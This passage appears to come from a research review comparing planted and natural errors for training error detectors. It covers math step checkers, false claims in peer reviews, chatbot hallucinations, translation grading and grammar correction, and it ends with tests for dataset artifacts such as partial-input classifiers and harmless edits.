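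The experiment also used ProcessBench to test whether training on planted errors in logic helps the Llama model find natural errors in mathematics. The model's average score rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with all 20,000. A Qwen model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human-labelled natural errors in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it had far more training data and was already specialised in mathematics.

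The improvement is hard to interpret. An untrained model can give nearly every solution the same verdict, which brings the harmonic mean close to zero. Training on any mixture of right and wrong steps might fix that, whatever the errors were. The later rise from 10.0 to 19.2 is more interesting because the model had already learned the task's format by then. On olympiad problems, the first 5,000 examples lowered the score slightly, from 5.3 to 4.1, and the full set raised it to 18.6. Training a model on the same number of natural errors would have shown how much of the remaining gap to 56.5 comes from the planted errors and how much from the small training set.

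Pala and colleagues added natural errors from a second generator to their training data. Their process reward model first trained on about 350,000 examples from PRM800K, whose solutions came from a version of GPT-4. Adding about 50,000 examples from Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, raised its score from 65.2 to 69.5 on ProcessBench, which tests natural errors, and from 65.0 to 67.7 on PRMBench, which tests planted ones. Both scores rose even though neither benchmark draws its solutions from Mistral. With 200,000 Mistral examples instead of 50,000, both fell slightly, to 68.75 and 67.4.

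## Prose: detectors trained on inserted falsehoods

A program can often confirm that a step in a calculation is wrong, but a person usually has to check a prose statement against a source. Labeling natural falsehoods therefore takes a lot of work, so many developers train detectors on falsehoods that a model has inserted. This training failed on the BBC summaries in Goyal and Durrett's study, but a newer study of peer reviews had better results.

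### False claims in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. A claim in a review counts as false if the paper contradicts it or doesn't support it. A model planted false claims by rewriting single sentences of real reviews, following instructions for a specific type of error, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison. A check then discarded rewrites that hadn't changed the meaning.

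The trained detectors had seen only planted errors, all in ICLR reviews. For a test on natural errors, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers and found 20 false claims. Human reviewers made these mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would find false claims in reviews written by a model.

| Detector | Natural errors caught | False alarms in 1,141 sound reviews | Precision |
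|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 of 20 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 of 20 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

The detector caught all 20 errors, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 83% to 100%, because a detector with a true recall of 83% would still catch all 20 about once in 40 tries. The untrained version of the same model missed only one error, a difference that could easily be chance. Training more clearly reduced false alarms, which fell by a quarter.

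Even so, only about one in 14 of the trained detector's alarms was correct. Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they ran it on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, where 11 of the 200 flagged claims they inspected were real errors. One error was saying that a paper used the model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another was saying that a method minimised a quantity it maximised. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had repeated a paper's own exaggerated claims.

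Without special training, Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 errors with only three false alarms. Its confidence interval for recall, 62% to 97%, overlaps with the trained detector's. Claude would be the better choice for most purposes, but Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first filter, which would cut the number of reviews to examine from 1,161 to 272.

Training seemed to help much more on planted errors. In a test where half of the NeurIPS reviews contained a planted error, the untrained Qwen3-32B caught 61% of them, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 35%. The version trained on ICLR reviews caught 85%, with roughly 13% false alarms. The untrained model caught a much larger share of the natural errors, which suggests that those were easier to detect, perhaps because the experts had to notice them first.

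The trained detector's false-alarm rate rose from 13% on the planted test to 22% on the natural test. The sound reviews in the planted test may have been unusually reliable, because the researchers kept only reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions. Some of the 252 false alarms could also be real errors that the experts missed.

### Rewriting a model's own answers

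Older planting methods mostly altered text written by people, which can look quite different from the model output a detector has to check. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, started with the target model's own answers. GPT-4 acted as a chatbot that was given relevant facts for each conversation, then rewrote each of its answers twice, once to make it faithful to the facts and once to make it unfaithful. The instructions didn't specify any types of error.

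The researchers trained a small model, T5-base, on these pairs and tested it on 312 ordinary GPT-4 answers, which crowd workers had labelled as supported or unsupported. The errors in this test were natural, although the researchers left out answers with uncertain labels. The table compares the new data with two older planted sets by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers.

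| Training data | Planted errors that add a new person, place or thing | Score on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FADE: names and other entities altered in human text | 67.5% | 0.625 |
| HaluEval: errors of set types added to human text | 37% | 0.702 |
| Rewritten GPT-4 answers | 16% | 0.762 |

Only 5% of GPT-4's natural errors added a new entity. GPT-4 more often attached an unsupported detail to something already in the conversation, and this error was about as common in the rewritten answers. So the detectors improved as the mix of errors became more natural. But 31% of the natural errors fitted none of the researchers' categories, compared with 5% of the errors in the rewritten answers, so the new method probably still misses some kinds of error.

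The detector's score also depended on the examples labelled "faithful". When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's original answers for these instead of the rewritten ones, the score fell to 0.683, below that of the detector trained on HaluEval. Mislabelling may explain the drop, since a manual check of 100 original answers found only 41 faithful. Rewriting raised this to just 51, so about half of the "faithful" training examples were still mislabelled. Better labels might help this detector as much as more realistic errors would.

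The gain was smaller on BEGIN, a collection of older chatbots' answers, each with one of three possible labels. The new data gave a score of 0.473, compared with 0.459 for the best older planted set.

### Inserting chosen kinds of error

Another approach is to tell the model that plants the errors which kinds to imitate. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), people chose three patterns: nonsensical replies, irrelevant content and inconsistent names or other entities. The method is meant to let developers choose patterns they have seen in their own products. A model received a description and an example of each pattern, wrote several faulty replies and picked the most convincing one. It also followed guidelines on the length, tone and other features of the correct replies, so that a detector couldn't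 rely on differences in style.

Detectors trained on these errors had an average F1 of 0.938 on three collections of conversations, compared with 0.613 for language models that were only asked to find the errors. However, all the test errors were also planted, using the same method as the training errors. When a different model planted the test errors, the average fell to 0.846. Training on errors from several models raised it to 0.878.

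Xie and colleagues also trained the detector with one error pattern left out at a time. On OpenDialKG, F1 for inconsistent entities dropped from 0.858 to 0.451 when the detector had trained only on the other two patterns. Scores for nonsensical and irrelevant replies hardly changed when those patterns were left out. A capable chatbot seems more likely to confuse two names than to talk nonsense, so the pattern the detector generalized to worst may be the most important. Training on errors from several models prevented most of the drop.

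The researchers acknowledge that their patterns may not cover all real errors, and that real errors wouldn't be split equally among the patterns. Zhang and colleagues also used conversations from OpenDialKG, and their score was 0.762, compared with the 0.920 that Xie and colleagues reported there. Only the lower score concerns natural errors, so we can't use the two scores to judge which detector would work better on a real chatbot.

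### Grading translations against a reference

Translation researchers use planted errors to train automatic graders, which they can test on the many real machine translations that experts have rated. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEScore, which grades a translation by comparing it with a human translation.

To train SEScore, a program applied up to five changes to an ordinary sentence by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words. After each change, a language model checked whether the old and new versions still implied each other. The program deducted one point if they did and five if they didn't. SEScore then learned to predict the total deduction from the original and altered sentences.

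The table shows how well several graders agreed with experts on real English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The figures are rank correlations averaged over four test sets.

| Grader | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| SEScore's language model without planted errors | 0.089 |
| Trained on planted errors, all counted as equally serious | 0.171 |
| SEScore, with severity | 0.195 |
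| PRISM, the best earlier grader without human ratings | 0.154 |
| COMET, trained on human ratings | 0.189 |

Crude planted errors therefore worked about as well as human ratings. The reference translation probably helps a great deal, because SEScore only has to estimate how much the differences between two texts matter, whereas a critic seldom has a correct answer to compare with.

The best kind of planted error depended on the language pair. Swapping words worked almost as well as combining all four kinds of change for Chinese to English, but was only moderately useful for English to German. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to the errors that translation systems actually make in each task.

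### Grading translations without a reference

Quality estimation is closer to a critic's work, because the grader sees only the source text and its translation. In *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of producing faulty translations for training. The oldest replaced random parts of a human translation with words to which a translation model gave a low probability. In the second, GPT-4 inserted errors on request. In the third, which they developed, a translation model translated the source text but kept words from the human translation wherever it gave them a high enough probability. Where the result differed from the human translation, the wording was mostly what the model would naturally write, and a second translation model judged which differences were errors.

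The test used real translations from 2023 in which people had marked the errors. The figures are rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100:

| Source of training errors | English–German, artificial data only | English–German, real data added | Chinese–English, artificial data only | Chinese–English, real data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely words | 24.1 | 37.9 | 6.5 | 39.3 |
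| GPT-4 on request | 12.1 | 35.0 | 30.5 | 36.4 |
| Guided translation | 35.8 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 46.4 |

The most natural errors gave the best results in every column. The choice of method mattered less once the grader had also trained on real translations with human labels. For English–German, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 24 points to 8. Geng and colleagues don't report results for a grader trained only on real data, so we can't tell how much the artificial errors improved it.

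The GPT-4 set was also much smaller, with 10,000 examples compared with 500,000 for each of the others. With only 10,000 examples, guided translation still produced a grader that ranked sentences better than the one trained on the GPT-4 set, but it was slightly worse at identifying which words were wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of realism by holding the error rate constant and varying how closely the artificial translations resembled real ones. The grader improved as the resemblance increased. But the strongest of their three translation models had an error rate of only 0.6%, and the best training data came from the middle one, which had a rate of 27%.

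The results also show that a model is a worse judge of translations when it shares the translator's blind spots. When the middle model judged its own translations, it labelled few of its errors, and the resulting grader had a correlation of 25.9. The correlation was 30.4 with a different judge of similar strength and 35.8 with a stronger one.

### Are natural falsehoods too rare?

Practitioners often justify planting falsehoods on the grounds that natural ones are scarce. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) calls natural falsehoods infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. Jing, Billa and Godbout, at the travel company Expedia, found too few errors in four sets of production data, so they had GPT-4o insert some (*On A Scale From 1 to 5*, 2024). In one summary of a customer's conversation, GPT-4o added that the booking cost about as much as a new iPhone 14, which a model trying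 to summarise the conversation would be unlikely to write.

Natural errors are scarce in peer reviews. Only 1.7% of the reviews in the natural test contained a false claim, so collecting 1,000 such reviews would mean checking about 58,000 against the papers. Errors were common in Zhang and colleagues' chatbot data, where 59 of 100 answers were unfaithful, but they were expensive to find. Human labels cost 20 cents each, so finding a natural error cost about 34 cents, compared with 0.8 cents for a rewritten answer. The natural errors might still have been worth the money, since training on a small labelled set worked better than training on a much larger artificial one for the BBC summaries.

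The case for planting errors is strongest where nobody has labelled natural ones. Geng and colleagues had no labelled Hebrew–English translations for training, but guided translation gave a correlation of 56.5, compared with 55.0 for CometKiwi, a leading grader trained on human labels for other languages. The two older planting methods reached only 25.9 and 31.7, so planting realistic errors matters more when labelled natural errors are scarce.

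Developers can also make natural errors more common. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe data sets whose creators withheld a document the model needed to answer a question, or chose questions likely to cause mistakes. The model still makes the errors itself, but the data sets overrepresent the kinds of errors that those conditions provoke.

Scarcity is a weaker reason to leave natural errors out of testing than out of training, because testing needs far fewer of them. Jing and colleagues used only planted errors for both. So did Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), whose detector for Sinhala–English translation, described in *Fact over Fiction*, had an F1 of 0.84 on planted errors. They then ran it on 1,485 real translations from each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 per system, but nobody checked how many of the flagged translations were wrong. For the peer-review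 detector, 20 natural errors among 1,161 reviews were enough to show that about 7% of its alarms were right, compared with 87% on the balanced test with planted errors.

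## Grammatical error correction: two decades of making errors realistic

Labelled natural errors are plentiful in research on grammar, though they were scarce in most of the research on false claims. Researchers have collected language learners' writing along with corrections. *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes several public collections. NUCLE contains 1,414 essays by students in Singapore, with 46,597 marked errors in about 1.2 million words. FCE contains 1,244 scripts from a Cambridge English exam. Lang-8 has about a million sentences from a website where native speakers correct learners' posts.

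People made these natural errors, so they can't show what language models get wrong. But researchers have enough of them to measure how closely planted errors match natural ones, and to train the same system on each kind and compare the results. Planted errors were standard in this field by 2022, when the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* described them as a core component of recent systems.

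Most of the research is on correction, where a program rewrites a faulty sentence. Some is on detection, where a program only marks the wrong words, which is closer to a critic's job. Both are usually scored with F0.5, which combines precision and recall as F1 does but gives precision more weight. Scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### One sentence, five methods

The table shows how five methods of planting errors might change the sentence "There were a lot of sheep." The two results with error tags are real outputs from *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2021), and the others are invented.

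| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise | There were a autumn of. |
| Insertion at learners' error rates | There were lot of sheep. |
| Translation into incorrect English | There was a lot of sheeps. |
| Error tag: noun inflection | There were a lot of sheeps. |
| Error tag: subject–verb agreement | There was a lot of sheep. |
| Fine-tuned language model | Their was alot of sheeps. |

The simplest programs delete, insert or replace words at random, while others follow hand-written rules. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (Rei, Felice and colleagues, 2017) reports that a team in 2006 used rules to plant one kind of mistake, confusing singular and plural nouns.

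Rozovskaya and Roth (2010), in *Training Paradigms for Correcting Errors in Grammar and Usage*, planted mistakes selectively so that the training examples would resemble the test examples as closely as possible. This could help with prepositions, for example, because a program trained only on correct text can't learn how often writers choose the wrong one. If learners who write "in" should have written "on" 5% of the time, planting that mistake at the same rate teaches the program to change "in" only when the context strongly suggests "on". Researchers still copy learners' error rates, as *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) does to study how learners' mistakes affect bias in language models.

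Rei and colleagues planted errors by training a translation system to turn corrected sentences back into the learners' originals, so it learned which mistakes learners make and in what context. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) did the same with a neural network.

Such systems tend to produce simple mistakes. Stahlberg and Kumar therefore gave their model a tag with each sentence, naming one of 25 types of error to make. By choosing how often to use each tag, they could aim for almost any mix of types. The control wasn't perfect. Given any of four tags, including the one for spelling, the model changed "sheep" to "sheeps". Given the tag for miscellaneous errors, it wrote "There were many sheep", which is correct. A corrector trained to turn that sentence back into the original would learn to make a needless change.

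Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2 to make mistakes in Estonian, Ukrainian and German. The fine-tuning needed only about 9,000 to 31,000 corrected sentences per language, while some earlier teams trained networks from scratch on 500,000 or more.

Newer projects have adapted these methods to other groups of writers. *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) uses error tags for Arabic, and *RILEC* (2026) plants mistakes typical of Russian speakers writing English.

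### Covering more types of error

Early methods planted only a few types of error. Felice and Yuan's well-known method planted five, which Rei and colleagues report made up 35.74% of the errors in a version of NUCLE. Planting those five gave a detector no extra training examples of the other 64%.

To find out whether wider coverage helps, Rei and colleagues added different planted errors to the same set of real ones. Besides translation, they tried a method that copies short patterns from learners' writing, such as "went shop" for "went shopping". The table shows how well the resulting detectors marked errors in FCE exam scripts:

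| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' errors only | 53.9% | 26.9% | 44.8 |
| Plus five planted types | 58.8% | 25.6% | 46.5 |
| Plus all types, from patterns | 62.5% | 24.7% | 47.8 |
| Plus all types, from translation | 58.4% | 28.8% | 48.4 |
| Plus patterns and translation | 60.7% | 28.1% | 49.1 |

Planting all error types beat planting five by only one or two points. Most of the improvement came from precision. The pattern method lowered recall even though it wasn't limited to particular types, so wide coverage doesn't guarantee that a detector will find more errors. Translation raised recall, possibly because it fitted the errors to their context better.

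### A person tries to spot the planted errors

Kasewa and colleagues' neural network produced more useful errors, which raised a detector's score on FCE from 48.2 to 55.6, compared with 49.1 for Rei and colleagues' best combination. Kasewa and colleagues also tested whether a person could recognise the planted errors. For each of three ways of choosing words from the network's predictions, they mixed 50 of its sentences with 50 faulty sentences by learners and asked one evaluator to pick out the sentences that were, with high confidence, artificial. The evaluator's best F1 was 39.39 out of 100, and Kasewa and colleagues concluded that most of their planted errors looked human.

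That score understates how well the evaluator did. In the round with the best F1, precision was 81.25% and recall was 26%, so the evaluator labelled 16 sentences artificial and was right about 13. Random picks would do that well only about once in 160 tries, so some of the planted errors were recognisable. F1 was low because the evaluator picked so few sentences. Someone who called all 100 sentences artificial would have scored 66.7 without recognising anything.

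Accuracy over all 100 sentences is easier to interpret. It was 60% in that round, 56% in another, and 50% for sentences made by beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sentence. The evaluator evidently couldn't tell these from real sentences, though another person might have done better.

The mix of errors was less convincing than the individual sentences. When Kasewa and colleagues sorted errors by part of speech, nouns accounted for 43% of the beam-search errors but only 13% of the learners' errors. The total variation distance between the two mixes was about 38%, slightly more than for the other two sampling methods. Yet beam search produced the best training data of the three. In this small comparison, making each sentence plausible seems to have mattered more than matching the learners' mix of errors.

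### Matching the mix of types

Stahlberg and Kumar tested more directly how much the right mix of error types helps. They took about 60,000 corrected sentences from learner collections and planted new errors in them. They then trained the same corrector on either the planted errors or the learners' original ones, so that only the errors differed. For the tagged errors, they copied the mix of types from the test set.

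| Errors in the final training stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.0% | 12.8% | 33.7 |
| Planted without tags | 57.6% | 20.6% | 42.4 |
| Planted with matching tags | 59.4% | 27.2% | 48.0 |
| Learners' own errors | 56.5% | 35.2% | 50.4 |

The tagged errors were nearly as good as the real ones by F0.5, but the corrector trained on the tagged errors had much lower recall. F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, so much of this gap doesn't show in the score. The 48.0 is also the best result among 15 variants scored on the same test, so it probably slightly overstates how well the method works.

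Stahlberg and Kumar also matched the planted errors to particular groups of writers. Native speakers make more punctuation and spelling mistakes than learners do, but fewer mistakes with words like "a" and "the". On about 500 sentences by native speakers, a corrector trained on planted errors in native speakers' proportions scored 42.9. Training on real errors from writers of mixed ability gave 42.1, and training on planted errors in learners' proportions gave at most 39.1.

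Much of the native mix's advantage on native speakers' sentences must have a cause other than matching, because it was also the best of the four planted mixes on all three tests with learners' sentences. It led the next-best mix by 3.8 points on native speakers' sentences and by 3.0 points on intermediate learners' sentences.

The right proportions mattered even less in pretraining. Stahlberg and Kumar planted errors in 200 million sentences from the web, used them early in a corrector's training, and finished with real learner errors. The final score was 51.4 without error tags, 54.5 when all 25 tags were equally common, and 54.7 when their proportions matched the test set. Almost all of the 3.3-point gain came from having a variety of errors.

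Planted errors can also be matched to individual sentences. Rahman (2022), in *Judge a Sentence by Its Content to Generate Grammatical Errors*, used one model to predict which types of error suited a sentence and another to plant them. A small corrector trained on 700,000 of these sentences scored 30.3 on one test, while one trained on the same number of Stahlberg and Kumar's sentences scored 26.3. The two scored almost the same on two other tests. Rahman's method also allowed several types of error per sentence, so matching errors to sentences may not explain the whole gain. Training on real errors still worked far better, giving a score of 44.0 on the first test.

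### Errors from language models

Luhtaru and colleagues compared errors from their fine-tuned Llama models with random noise. They trained correctors on the planted errors first and on learners' errors afterwards. These are the final F0.5 scores:

| Planted errors used first | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Random noise, 1 million sentences | 68.1 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
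| Llama's errors, 100,000 sentences | 67.9 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama's errors, 1 million sentences | 70.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |

Correction models trained on a million sentences with Llama's errors scored one to two points higher than models trained on a million sentences with random noise. With only 100,000 sentences of Llama's errors, they scored slightly lower than models trained on a million sentences of noise in two of the three languages. Noise costs almost nothing to make, whereas planting errors in 100,000 Ukrainian sentences with GPT-3.5, another method in the study, cost $172.

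Luhtaru and colleagues also manually checked 100 Estonian sentences from each of several models. Between 25% and 45% of the changes were problematic, for example because the model swapped in a synonym or altered the meaning. GPT models made fewer such changes, but the fine-tuned Llama model produced a mix of errors closer to that of real learners.

All the models planted too few missing-punctuation and word-order errors. Correctors trained only on the models' output fixed far fewer errors of those types than a corrector trained on learners' errors. CriticGPT had a similar problem with bugs that were rare in its training data.

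Recent work has made the mix of error types more realistic, but there are often still too few planted errors. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned a model to write whole essays with every mistake labelled. The mix was close to that of real learners, especially for FCE, but the essays generally contained too few errors. They were still useful for training a program that grades essays. With larger training sets, they worked better in 11 of 12 comparisons than essays from a model trained without error labels. With 50 to 200 essays, the results were mixed.

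### When crude errors were good enough

In other experiments, very unrealistic errors worked well as long as training ended with real ones. *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added random noise to 1.25 million news sentences at rates from 10% to 100% of the words, trained a corrector on each version, and then fine-tuned it on learners' errors. Noise at a rate of 10% made the corrector worse than one trained on learners' errors alone. The best rate was 40%, but even rates of 80% or more, which leave sentences close to gibberish, improved the corrector.

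Wang and colleagues had removed all sentences without corrections from their learner data, and the remaining sentences needed about 34 edits per 100 words. The best rate of planted errors was fairly close to this natural rate, though very high rates did no harm.

The results for error types give less support to the idea that planted errors need to be realistic. In the learner data, 29% of the errors were missing words, 12% were unnecessary words and 59% were wrong words. Wang and colleagues compared four mixes of random noise, and the mix closest to these proportions gave the worst result. The best mix made the three types equally common across the planted and real data combined. However, the wrong words were chosen at random, so even the closest mix was realistic only in its proportions.

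Wang and colleagues also planted errors by translation, and these errors looked much more natural. A corrector trained on a random sample of the resulting sentences did worse than one trained without planted errors, apparently because the sentences contained too few errors. Results improved when they kept only sentences with more errors, and again when they balanced the types of error.

The corrector GECToR also got strong results without realistic planted errors. According to *LM-Critic* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2021), it trained on crudely corrupted sentences and then on about a million real sentences paired with corrections. It scored 72.4 on a standard test, compared with 70.4 for Stahlberg and Kumar's single model, which had trained on their tagged errors as well as real ones. On another test, GECToR scored 65.3 and their model scored 66.6. GECToR predicts edits instead of rewriting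 the sentence, so the difference in design could hide a benefit from more realistic errors.

### Collecting real errors with a model as judge

The internet is full of real grammatical errors, but most come without a correction. Yasunaga and colleagues used a language model to help supply the corrections. They couldn't treat every improbable sentence as ungrammatical, because a correct sentence may contain rare words. For example, GPT-2 gave "Alice likes cats" a lower probability than "Better that it".

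Their judge, LM-Critic, instead compares a sentence with about 100 slightly altered versions of itself. It accepts the sentence if GPT-2 assigns none of them a higher probability. On roughly 600 pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, LM-Critic rejected 65% of the faulty ones and about a quarter of the corrected ones.

The researchers started with a corrector trained on crude planted errors and 10 million sentences from Yahoo Answers and old versions of Wikipedia articles. They then took these steps:

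1. LM-Critic sorted the sentences into good and bad.
2. The corrector rewrote the bad ones, and the researchers kept each rewrite that LM-Critic accepted.
3. A second model trained on these pairs in reverse, to learn how to plant similar errors.
4. That model corrupted the good sentences, and the researchers kept each result that LM-Critic rejected.
5. The corrector trained on both sets of pairs.

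This raised the corrector's score by an average of 7.7 points on four tests. Without LM-Critic's checks, the same procedure raised it by less than one point on average, so even a mediocre judge was very useful for filtering the training data. GECToR, which had already trained on a million real pairs, gained only 0.5 points.

Errors that LM-Critic can't detect are less likely to enter the training set. LM-Critic often failed to detect missing commas and quotation marks, because GPT-2 sometimes assigned the faulty version a higher probability.

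A stronger model can supply the corrections directly. In *Introducing OmniGEC*, Kovalchuk, Romanyshyn and Ivaniuk (2025) had GPT-4o-mini correct posts from Reddit and Telegram. Volunteers graded samples of the Ukrainian corrections from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for Reddit and 3.66 for Telegram. Human edits to Wikipedia averaged 3.05, partly because some of them updated facts instead of fixing grammar. Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overcorrect, which could teach a corrector to change text that is already correct.

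### Which lessons apply to model errors

The most transferable lesson is probably to train first on a wide variety of planted errors and then on real ones. The same two-stage approach helped bug detectors. Matching the exact proportions of natural errors seems less important if enough real errors are available for the second stage. If they aren't, a rough count of natural errors by type could at least show which types the planting method underproduces.

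The finding that very high error rates do no harm may not carry over to critics. Most sentences in FCE, a collection of learners' writing, needed a correction, whereas a critic may review mostly correct work. Bug detectors needed a great deal of correct code in their training data before their warnings were useful.

LM-Critic's test also relies on the judge being different from the writer. GPT-2 was trained on a huge amount of mostly fluent text, so it usually assigns a higher probability to correct grammar than to a learner's mistake. When a model judges its own work, much of that difference can disappear, because the model may miss the same kinds of errors it makes. Running tests avoids this problem for code.

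Learners' mistakes also change slowly, so Nguyen could still use FCE, which dates from 2011, in 2026. A collection of a generator's errors may be out of date by the next version, but a company can have its generator, unlike learners, attempt thousands of new tasks whenever it likes.

A model can make learners' mistakes without anyone planting them. *Dango* (2026) describes a language model built to imitate someone who starts out knowing only their first language. As it began to learn a second language, it left out articles and used unnatural phrases, as human learners do. With more training, it stopped making these mistakes.

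## Tests for telltale traces of planting

In one of the grammar studies, a person could pick out some of the planted errors by eye. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn much fainter signs of planting. Most training sets for critics encourage this because somebody edited only the faulty examples, so any trace of the editing predicts the right answer.

Models told to plant errors sometimes announce them, as Wu and colleagues' models did, but announcements are fairly easy to filter out. Xi and colleagues, who planted errors in scientific papers, had a fresh copy of the planting model check whether each altered passage openly admitted an error or just repeated a limitation the paper already mentioned. This check removed only 66 of 13,179 errors, but subtler traces need other tests.

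### Sentences written to order

The worry about such artifacts goes back to a task called natural language inference. A model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or can't be true. For a large collection called SNLI, crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, so the false hypotheses were in effect planted errors.

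Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than guessing. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%, and about 53% of the time on the more varied MultiNLI, where the most common answer scores 35%.

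The workers had fallen into habits. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men, and a worker's false hypothesis was that she was not taking money for her sticks. Words like "no" and "nobody" were strong signs of a false hypothesis. So was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. For hypotheses that might be true, workers often added a purpose, such as the woman selling sticks to provide for her family. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

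A model could exploit the overall pattern of these artifacts, although they don't make any single example wrong and even the most revealing words appeared in only a small share of the sentences. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy questions, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. It had evidently learned something besides the artifacts, but its overall score overstated how much.

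Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily fix the problem. If we remove every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two groups and becomes a sign that a hypothesis isn't false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels instead. For a critic, that would mean putting similar edits into sound work.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the top signs of a false hypothesis. Its training method gives less weight to examples whose label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. This raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, but SNLI's test set contains the same artifacts, so using them improves a model's score and the test can't show the method's full benefit.

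### Hiding part of the input

The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input test, which researchers could also use on planted errors. They could hide the reviewed paper from a detector of false claims in peer reviews, or hide the user's request from a code critic. If either one still does better than chance, the remaining text contains some clue to the planted errors.

An error found without the request or source may have been revealed by legitimate evidence rather than by traces of planting. A wrong sum can be spotted without knowing the question, and code that builds one list and then divides by the length of another looks suspicious even without the request. The test is most informative when only the missing source could reveal the error, as with a changed date in a summary.

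A partial-input test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a critic with the full input uses it. Splitting the test into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues did, helps to check whether it does. The hard items are those that a partial-input detector gets wrong, so the critic's score on them shows how well it does when the shortcut is no help.

Natural errors can have artifacts too. In Eslamloo and Roy's pairs of real Java bugs and their fixes, the buggy function was usually the shorter one. In Mahmud's hardware study, some of the apparent bugs were only quirks of the simulator. A partial-input test is therefore worth running on both planted and natural errors.

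### Separating the edit from the flaw

A more direct method is to vary the editing and the flaw independently. Here is an invented detector's record on four groups of programs, showing the share of each group that it flags as faulty:

| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 90% | 70% |
| Unedited | 35% | 10% |

The usual test with planted errors compares edited flawed programs with unedited sound ones. On that test, the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. But it also flags 70% of the sound programs that received a harmless edit. Editing a sound program raises the chance of an alarm by 60 points, and adding a flaw to the edit raises it by only another 20. So three quarters of the 80-point difference between recall and the false-alarm rate comes from detecting the edit.

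In real use, where nobody has edited anything, the detector catches 35% of the natural errors (bottom row). If one program in ten is faulty, 28% of its alarms will be right, compared with the 50% that the usual test would have predicted. The detector still has some use, since it flags flawed programs more often than sound ones in both rows, but it is much worse than its test score suggests.

Among the sound programs, the difference between 70% and 10% can only come from the editing, as long as the programs are otherwise alike. Among the flawed ones, the difference between 90% and 35% could also arise because the planted errors are easier to find. The edited sound group is therefore the most useful addition to an ordinary test, and it takes little effort to add because it needs no natural errors.

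Harmless edits have to resemble the harmful ones. Ideally the same person or model makes both, in the same sorts of places and at similar length. If the planter rewrites whole lines to insert bugs but only renames variables in the harmless edits, a detector can tell the two groups apart by the style of editing. Somebody also has to check that the harmless edits really are harmless, or some of the detections counted as false alarms will be real errors.

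### Two experiments with harmless edits

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a detector of machine-written text could also tell false text from true. They had a language model extend CNN articles by answering questions about them, and people labelled each answer true or false. Both the true and the false groups of articles therefore contained a machine-written sentence. The detector, the strongest of its kind at the time, could accurately recognise a single machine-written sentence in a human article, but it was right only 71% of the time when it had to separate the false additions from the true ones.

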